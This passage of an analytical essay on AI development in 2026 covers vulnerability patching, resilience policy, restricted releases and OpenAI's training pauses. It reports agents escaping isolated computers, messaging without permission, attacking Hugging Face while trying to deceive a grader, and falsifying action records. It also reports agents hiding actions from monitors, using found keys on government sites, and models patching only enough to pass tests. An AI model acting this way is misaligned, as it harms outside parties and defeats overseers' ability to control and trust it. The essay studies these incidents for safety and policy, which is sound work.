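*What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), an analysis from Microsoft, likewise found that real attacks concentrate on a small, damaging subset of flaws. A security team that can identify this subset does not have to install every patch at the same speed, but it may have very little time to install the ones that matter. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7. A business that updates its software once a month will often be too late. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reported Rapid7's finding that attackers began using severe flaws within three days on average, though the company saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked.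 That 8% may be an undercount, because an attacker who used AI to prepare may leave no trace of it.

Defenders have also used AI to write patches, with mixed results. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. They varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information they supplied and whether the model could check its work and try again. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests but didn't fix the underlying fault.

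*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a related weakness in how these tools are measured. Benchmark scores often fail to distinguish a patch that fixes a flaw from one that only stops the program from crashing. The sample of six flaws is small and deliberately difficult, and developers have since released stronger models, but the results help explain why faster discovery did not bring equally fast repair.

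Large organisations spent heavily to catch up. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. Hendrix and Faler reported that outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency suggested that hurried patches were breaking things. Small organisations have to fix the same flaws without a workforce of that size.

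Nobody has measured directly whether defenders repaired weaknesses faster than attackers gained tools, and the nearest substitute is the list of exploited flaws. Attackers used more flaws than the year before, so defenders did not come out ahead on that measure, but they avoided the disaster that the number of disclosures might suggest. The list counts distinct flaws, not victims or damage, so it could miss a year in which attackers did much more harm with a few flaws. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI had a measurable effect on the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the flaws AI finds are more likely to let an attacker run programs remotely on a victim's machine.

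What happens next depends on whether the supply of flaws is running out. Dontje argued that there is only so much old code, and Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through it. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in November that the surge had peaked. That same month Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was a few months away and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Both could be right about different models, since a given model will slow down after finding most of the flaws it can, and a stronger one may then find flaws that its predecessor could not.

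The flaws would have existed without Mythos, and another developer's model would eventually have found them. Sharing Mythos gave defenders a head start, which is strong evidence for early access but weaker evidence for general release, because the benefit depended on attackers not having the same model at the same time. Years of public chatbots had not prepared the software industry. Security specialists had been talking about a "Vulnpocalypse" for months before April, but mass patching began only when reports of the flaws arrived.

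### From iterative deployment to resilience

In its November 2025 recommendations, OpenAI called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity, having earlier presented adaptation as something that would mostly follow from using AI. It argued that no single company or law had made the internet safe enough to use, and that encryption, technical standards, monitoring and emergency response teams had together reduced the risk to a level people could accept.

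In April 2026, Altman called resilience "an expansion" of iterative deployment. He said that if models make it easier to create a new pathogen, society will need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He also said that as models become better at hacking, people should quickly use them to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He expected that OpenAI might sometimes have to give users less freedom in exchange for more resilience.

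Two months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, defined AI resilience as the organisations, systems and people that let a society anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption by AI. They compared it to the seat belts, driving licences and crash tests that made cars broadly beneficial. The same month, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that included AI education, help for workers and the labelling of deepfakes under resilience. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's charitable arm, then made resilience its next major programme, which Zaremba introduced in *Resilience in the age of AI*.

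The change strengthens the argument against an objection early critics could fairly make, that launching a chatbot does not build a vaccine factory or repair a power grid. OpenAI now says somebody has to do that work and offers to pay for some of it. But relying more on deliberate projects makes adaptation less dependent on releases, because a government can stockpile masks and a software company can replace old code while training is halted.

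Zaremba wrote that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades for electricity, but would have only years for AI. He concluded that people must build the defences alongside the technology. The short time available could also be a reason to slow the technology down, and Altman and Pachocki partly agreed. They wanted an international organisation able to coordinate action such as "slowing frontier development when needed", so that resilience, safety and alignment could keep pace. Altman had made a similar concession in February 2023, when he wrote that society might need a slowdown to adapt.

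Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writing for himself in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), called finding software flaws the first of a series of abilities that both attackers and defenders can use. He expected each ability to prompt an urgent project to put the good uses ahead of the bad, and he expected these projects to overlap. Overlapping projects would compete for the same officials, engineers and money. A slower pace of development would help even if it shortened no single project, because people could finish one before starting the next.

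### Whether institutions would use more time

The strongest reply to this case for slowing down is that institutions lag behind AI at any pace of development. If the EU needs five years to apply a law and schools reverse their policies every few years, a pause might end with everyone as unprepared as before. OpenAI made a similar point about national security in its early 2026 newsletter, warning governments that waiting for certainty could mean "ceding adaptation time to competitors". OpenAI called the gap between what AI can do and how institutions use it a "capability overhang". This overhang differs from the computing power that builds up during a pause, and it can grow while companies release models continuously.

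In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also treat institutions as the limit. They take AI seriously as a transformative technology, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects more than AI's capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may propose drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. Unlike some who stop at this observation, they ask whether regulators can speed up the trials without making them less safe.

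They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, and opponents of the industry who rely mainly on slowing capabilities. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving existing arrangements becomes the goal. They consider resilience the most neglected defence, and think it depends on reforming institutions as well as giving them more time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments can either invest heavily in resilience now or later be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

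This debate involves two lags, the time an institution needs to respond and how far the technology moves in that time. The table uses the 32 months between ChatGPT's launch and the first EU duties for general-purpose models, and various assumed intervals between major new models.

| Illustrative case | Time to produce a rule | Interval between major models | New models before the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
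| Rapid progress | 32 months | 6 months | 5.3 |
| Yearly models | 32 months | 12 months | 2.7 |
| Slower progress | 32 months | 24 months | 1.3 |
| Slower progress, and slower legislators | 64 months | 24 months | 2.7 |

In the third row, legislators are no faster than before, but their rule is only about one model out of date. They lag at any pace of AI development, but by less when it is slower. The objection succeeds in the fourth row, where the slowdown gains nothing because halving the speed of AI also halves the speed of government, as nobody feels any urgency.

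The events of these four years support both sides of the argument. Bank of America's contractors and the EU Parliament's amendments came after a visible shock, which suggests that institutions move faster under pressure. The two US research agencies acted on a forecast, before the danger was widespread. Some delays had little to do with motivation. The EU still lacked technical standards after years of intense public interest in AI, and patches that engineers rushed out appear to have caused outages. Testing a repair, training teachers or running a trial of a new classroom method takes a minimum amount of time, however alarmed people are. Slower AI development would help with such work even if institutions never became any quicker.

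## 2026: restricted releases, incidents during training and OpenAI's two pauses

The adaptation premise depends on the public being able to use each new generation of AI. In 2026 this was no longer true of some of the strongest models, because developers or the US government restricted who could use them. The year's most serious failures also happened out of public view, during training and evaluation inside OpenAI, which twice halted part of its training.

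### How general release stopped being the default

In April, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview only with selected organisations, which gave them a head start on repairing software. In November it offered one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

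The US government became involved in June, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), described the result as licensing in practice.

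Altman had proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but he wanted it to apply safety standards that developers would know in advance. The Information reported that, as of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. That made it hard for outsiders to tell what would lead officials to hold a model back.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Restriction | Who decided |
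|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations only | Anthropic |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic's two most advanced models | Withdrawn from use | US Commerce Department |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 | Limited first release | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| August | Astra, OpenAI's next major model | Release delayed | OpenAI |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations only | Anthropic |
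| 30 November | Anthropic's new frontier models | No general release for the time being | Anthropic |

Anthropic's halt on 30 November went furthest because it applied to models the company had not yet announced. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made ending the halt conditional on better filters against misuse.

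The public could still use frontier models such as Fable 5.2, and by November OpenAI had publicly released Astra models too. But in 2023 OpenAI had treated public release as the normal end of a model's development, and by 2026 someone first had to decide that a strong model was safe enough for everyone. Most of the restrictions concerned what people might do with a model, especially hacking. Better filters can address that danger, but they will not help if the model itself acts against its developer's wishes.

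### When the strongest models stay inside the company

By late November, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their next models could ever go on sale. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

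Internal deployment separates two premises that OpenAI had usually presented together, that capability grows continuously and that society adapts as it grows. Suppose a company trains a new model every four months but releases only every third one. Its researchers see three small steps a year and can apply the lessons of each to the next, while everyone else sees one large step. The continuity premise can then hold inside the company even though adaptation fails outside it.

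If the company releases none of its strongest models, the public may not notice the advances until something goes wrong. Altman warned the US Senate in 2023 against building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once. Keeping the system internal permanently avoids a sudden release, but society still has to live with whatever the company does with it.

People can learn something about a model they cannot use. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, the public learned from the published proof that such a system existed. Mills also described a proposal to keep frontier models inside the companies and offer outsiders products based on them, for work in fields such as science and mathematics. These products would spread some of the benefits, but a hospital that received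 a new drug designed by an AI would learn little about how to defend its computers against an AI.

Restricted access helps adaptation more than internal use alone. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, the organisations that used it to repair their software would have had only the company's claim that the danger was real.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. As an experiment, Amodei committed the company to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait gives staff a short time to study a model before using it to develop a stronger one, but it gives outsiders no experience with the model.

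The employees Mills interviewed feared that executives would choose profits over safety. A company that withholds a model from customers gives up revenue, but it still has a commercial incentive to use the model to develop its next products.

### Iterative deployment without the public

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to apply the term "iterative deployment" to models that were not available to customers. On 20 July it published an account of a model built for long-running tasks. It had paused internal use of the model after seeing behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

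In one case, OpenAI was testing the model internally on a public benchmark whose participants compete to train a small language model with the fewest steps. The company told it to report its results only on an internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for public entries. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got around the restrictions on outside access and posted an entry on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries built on the idea. No harm came of this, but a company cannot always take back what an internal model sends out.

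OpenAI then trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that could interrupt its work. When the company replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

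Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing internal use and for describing the problems in detail. But he thought the company was treating symptoms, because a model that will get around its instructions whenever this helps it finish a task is still misaligned, even if a monitor stops it more often.

The episode supports the learning premise but not the adaptation premise. On the day OpenAI published its post, its security staff established that other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems.

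### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in these tests escaped their isolated computers, communicated without permission and attacked OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of this activity, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

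The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on their test. No person had told them to attack it. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks (22% of the test) made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they spent more effort on a task.

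Most of them already had an answer that would have earned full marks, and the attack improved none of their scores. In their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so they kept looking for a way to deceive the grader.

The danger had been visible for weeks:

- On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left the first message for other agents.
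- In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation. The people leading it did not know the significance of the messages, and the company resumed testing once it had repaired the affected service.
- On 8 July, agents began communicating again, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.
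- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
- On 19 July, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to unusual activity. The company connected it with Hugging Face the next day and publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

Hugging Face reported the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

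OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Critics of the idea that AI will give such warnings had worried that the first serious attempt might also be the last, but this one was not. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he argued that a similarly misaligned group of more capable agents could have caused catastrophic damage. He also argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had been its own.

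### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety laboratory Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The Washington Examiner noted in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) that people had previously believed only one or two agents were involved.

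The agents divided the work among themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. The investigators also found that agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. A developer needs to be able to trust these records to learn from its models' mistakes. The investigators could reconstruct much of what happened because the models still wrote down their reasoning, but this evidence was becoming less dependable as models improved.

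The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not assess the earlier training failures or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

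METR also admitted that it had considered how its report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators. Outside researchers need an invitation to examine an internal model, but they can examine a public product whether or not its maker likes the results.

Another incident became known only because the agents had left traces in public. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant wiki for German software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

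### Whether OpenAI needed the attack to learn from it

The incident taught OpenAI things it had not learned from weaker models. Agents that were supposed to work alone had organised themselves into a large group, adopted goals from one another and continued for days. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught agents to work in teams. Researchers could hardly have studied this side effect in chatbots that did not work in teams. This supports Anthropic's 2023 argument that some safety problems appear only in frontier models. If OpenAI had stopped training in April, it would have avoided the attack but also delayed these lessons.

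The models failed during training and evaluation, and the evidence came from OpenAI's own records, not from public release. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to one of the models and found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common as the run continued.

OpenAI had much of this evidence before the attack. More than six weeks passed between the internal team's observations in late May and the intrusion into Hugging Face. If the company had halted the work in June and examined its records, it might have learned about the messages and the cheating without harm to outsiders. It could also have removed tasks that no model had solved. It needed staff to investigate the warnings and clear rules about who could stop the work.

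Some lessons from public products would also have helped. OpenAI left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers because the test was meant to measure what the models could do. In an experiment after the incident, the standard ChatGPT instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise computer systems by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI was already reading the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. It estimated that its newer monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

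That is encouraging for the continuity premise, because methods developed for earlier models still worked on a stronger one. But the company improved its monitoring after the incident, so the estimate may be too favorable. A hundredfold reduction also doesn't guarantee safety when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the number joining the attack had fallen in proportion, seven of the 700 would still have joined. The number could also have been zero or much higher, because the agents influenced one another.

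In this case, customers used their models under stronger safeguards than the researchers did, even though people tend to think of a model as safely contained until its developer releases it.

### The first pause

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through their tools, then restarted the runs one at a time. It also quarantined the model mainly responsible.

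On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have "Critical" cybersecurity abilities, the most serious level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Astra had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House it would delay the release.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold because the company first wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment from smaller experiments.

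OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers, test their security and extend its monitoring. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if a serious alarm goes off and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first so that it could resume sooner than some other work.

OpenAI's pause over Astra is the best evidence so far for the claim that developers will hold back. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety, and that its Preparedness Framework had committed it to doing so once a model reached the Critical level. The company honoured that commitment before Astra had harmed anyone. By contrast, Anthropic had in February withdrawn its own promise to stop training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability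 to control it.

The evidence is weaker because OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face attack and was also facing public scrutiny and a call from laboratory staff for slower progress. Nobody can tell whether it would have stopped for Astra alone. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had shown how urgent they were.

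Competition did not prevent the pause, either. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI paused anyway, and Anthropic then halted some of its own training. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher had welcomed both halts but said that next time the companies should act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

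### The second pause

OpenAI's new safeguards failed within weeks. In September, an internal research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, and nothing it has disclosed suggests damage on the scale of July's.

On 25 September, OpenAI revealed that it was also reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), agents had used access keys they found to collect data from the Department of Education, all of which was already public. Other agents had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The evaluation group Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed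 to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Both agencies said they had found no harm.

Within hours of these disclosures, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. The company later attributed the pause to the research model's internet access, although the timing had suggested that the government incidents were the reason.

| | First pause | Second pause |
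|---|---|---|
| Announced | 18 August | 25 September |
| Main reasons | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking abilities | A research model's access to the internet |
| What OpenAI halted | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models |
| Condition for resuming | For the largest run, tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Confidence that it had additional safeguards |
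| When work resumed | After two weeks, except the largest run and other work that did not yet meet the new rules | 1 October |

OpenAI resumed work six days after announcing the second pause but did not say so publicly until 23 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use had restarted. OpenAI now barred internet access during frontier training, a simple rule that would have blocked one of the main routes to harm in July.

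OpenAI had also set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its isolated computers. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, whose developers then published corrected versions.

OpenAI therefore learned a good deal during a halt to training, contrary to what the pause premise would suggest, partly because it kept running AI agents in its security tests. Those tests would have been possible under a rule against further training but not under a rule against all use of advanced models. OpenAI did not withdraw its existing products during either pause, so customers and institutions could also keep learning from them.

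OpenAI itself decided when it had met its conditions. The day before it announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

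The two pauses therefore support only part of the stopping premise. OpenAI was willing to stop, and its mistakes stayed small enough to correct. But its models had already attacked another company when it stopped its research runs, and its first corrections did not prevent another escape. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November the company's leaders said the September halt had come "at a real competitive cost". They gave this as a reason for shared rules, so that cautious developers would not fall behind. OpenAI published no estimate of the cost, which it had an interest in emphasising because it was arguing for shared rules.

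The permanent safeguards may reduce OpenAI's output more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. A company that monitored everything it ran on a fixed supply of computing power would get only 83% as much work done (1 ÷ 1.2), equivalent to losing almost nine weeks a year. The true loss would be smaller, because monitoring applies to only part of a developer's computing. But if OpenAI accepts this kind of loss all year round, a two-week halt is not an extraordinary sacrifice.

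Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it had halted general releases. Investors may have expected the halt to be short or taken it as a sign of how capable the next model was, so the rise does not show that a developer can withhold a model without losing money.

Two weeks was also too short for an overhang to matter. If the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year, it grows by only about 5% in two weeks, so even a company that used all the accumulated power at once would make no noticeable jump. Because the pauses were so short, they are weak evidence about a halt lasting a year or more. A developer may lose a little ground to its rivals in two weeks, but it could lose its place at the frontier if it stopped for a year while they continued. OpenAI's experience counters the claim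 that a company cannot stop at all without serious harm to its competitive position, but it doesn't show how long a company could stop alone.

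## July to December 2026: developers ask for slower progress while Anthropic still rejects a pause

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work in 2026, but their leaders doubted that any company could slow AI for long on its own. From July they asked governments and rival developers to help slow the whole industry. Amodei still rejected a pause. He defended slower progress on the grounds that researchers learn about safety by working with capable models, a claim OpenAI had once used against the 2023 pause letter.

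### The staff letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that 1,134 people signed it on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Amodei was among them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that other senior executives had signed.

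The signatories were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. Mowshowitz quoted most of their text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and political tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Inspectors would need, for example, a way to tell how much computing power each developer was using to improve its models.

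The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI if that became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They did not specify what would make a slowdown necessary or how slow progress should then be, and their statement did not commit their employers to anything.

By that evening, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind, according to a count Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The count used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, so the overall figure of 4% is weak evidence of what most employees believed.

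Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the prisoner's dilemma that the title refers to, two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by refusing, whatever the other does. Two laboratories might both want more time for safety work and still race, because if only one slowed down, the other could take its customers. A rule requiring both to slow down removes the temptation to race if each can check that the other is obeying it.

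The comparison fits a long slowdown better than a short one. In the next two months, OpenAI twice stopped some of its training without any such rule, and Anthropic later delayed a training run. Neither company stopped long enough to risk losing its place at the frontier.

### OpenAI's chief scientist asks for slowdowns

State legislators joined the appeal on 4 September. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they called the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged developers to work together. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by rushing ahead of safety research.

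Two days later Pachocki published "An Alien Mind", the essay in which he acknowledged that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. AI agents were by then doing much of the company's research work. Fortune (2026), citing another OpenAI post, reported that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level in mid-August since the company began tracking them in January 2025. Some internal teams had stopped holding office hours because agents now solved most of the problems researchers used to bring. People still set research priorities and had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

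Pachocki expected that this progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences. He did not think any laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards. He wanted these standards to be widely required for continued development and enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

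Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He did not say who would decide when this was needed, or how confident the company had to be in its safety methods before it could continue. He also said OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He was therefore asking the industry to slow a process that his own company was working to bring about. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI would prefer everyone to slow down but is unwilling to fall behind by slowing down alone, which is the situation the July signatories had described.

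According to Constantin, Altman took the request to the UN Security Council in September, saying that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Later that month, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote that two developments had convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face attack had also shown what misaligned agents could do as a group. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

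He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
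3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators by November. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a weakness, because it depended on an invitation from OpenAI and lasted six days. The evaluators address that weakness if they can speak freely.

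Embedded evaluators can determine how fast a company is moving but cannot slow it down. The slowdown would come from the second and third steps, which Anthropic could not take alone. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law, for instance, can bar rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

### Why Amodei thinks 2026 is different from 2023

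Amodei had not changed his mind about the 2023 pause letter. He wrote in September that a pause had "made little sense" then, because its supporters could not say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying alignment on them to learning about human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

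Current models, by contrast, were "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what could go wrong. He believed that if researchers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the danger.

OpenAI had said in 2023 that its best safety work came from its most capable models, and Amodei agrees that researchers need capable models to study. But OpenAI concluded that developers should continue, while Amodei concludes that they should slow down, because they now have more to learn from existing models than they can learn before the next ones arrive. Soares and Alexander had said much the same about the models of 2023. They therefore disagree with Amodei about when models became informative enough to justify stopping to study them.

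Amodei's answer is plausible for the problems that worry him most, since researchers could hardly have learned how 1,200 agents organise an attack by studying GPT-4. But the contrast with bacteria is too strong. GPT-4 had already deceived a worker during testing, and the Bing chatbot had threatened its users. Though these failures were crude, researchers could have used them to study why training produces such behaviour and how to remove it.

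### Whether the argument would always postpone a pause

Researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's. If that is a good reason to delay a pause now, it will be a good reason again next year, and no pause will ever begin.

Amodei can answer that waiting is also risky. Suppose developers can manage only one year-long pause, and would learn twice as much from it if they began it a year later. Waiting is then better only if the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime is below 50%. They could lose it because a catastrophe happened first or a less careful rival caught up. If they would learn only a fifth more by waiting, the chance has to be below about 17% (1 − 1/1.2).

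In 2023 models were improving quickly and few people expected a catastrophe within a year. Both facts favoured waiting to slow down. By September 2026 Amodei thought agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. On that estimate, delaying a slowdown by another year would be very risky, even if it produced much more informative models. His argument is therefore consistent and does not postpone a slowdown indefinitely.

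It is harder to apply in advance, because the deception and hacking that make a model informative about alignment also make it dangerous. A developer that waits for informative failures will begin to slow down only when such failures are already possible, and may recognise the moment only after one has happened. Amodei gave an actual attack as one of his two reasons for changing course. The illustrative calculation also assumes a single pause. If developers could have stopped for six months in 2023 and again in 2026, the first pause would have shortened the second only a little.

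### Whether extra time in 2023 could have built institutions

Alignment research was only one possible use of a pause. The signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted regulators, audits and shared safety rules, which people could have worked on however weak the models were. In his September essay, Amodei gives more time for public deliberation as a further benefit of pacing, and that benefit was also available in 2023.

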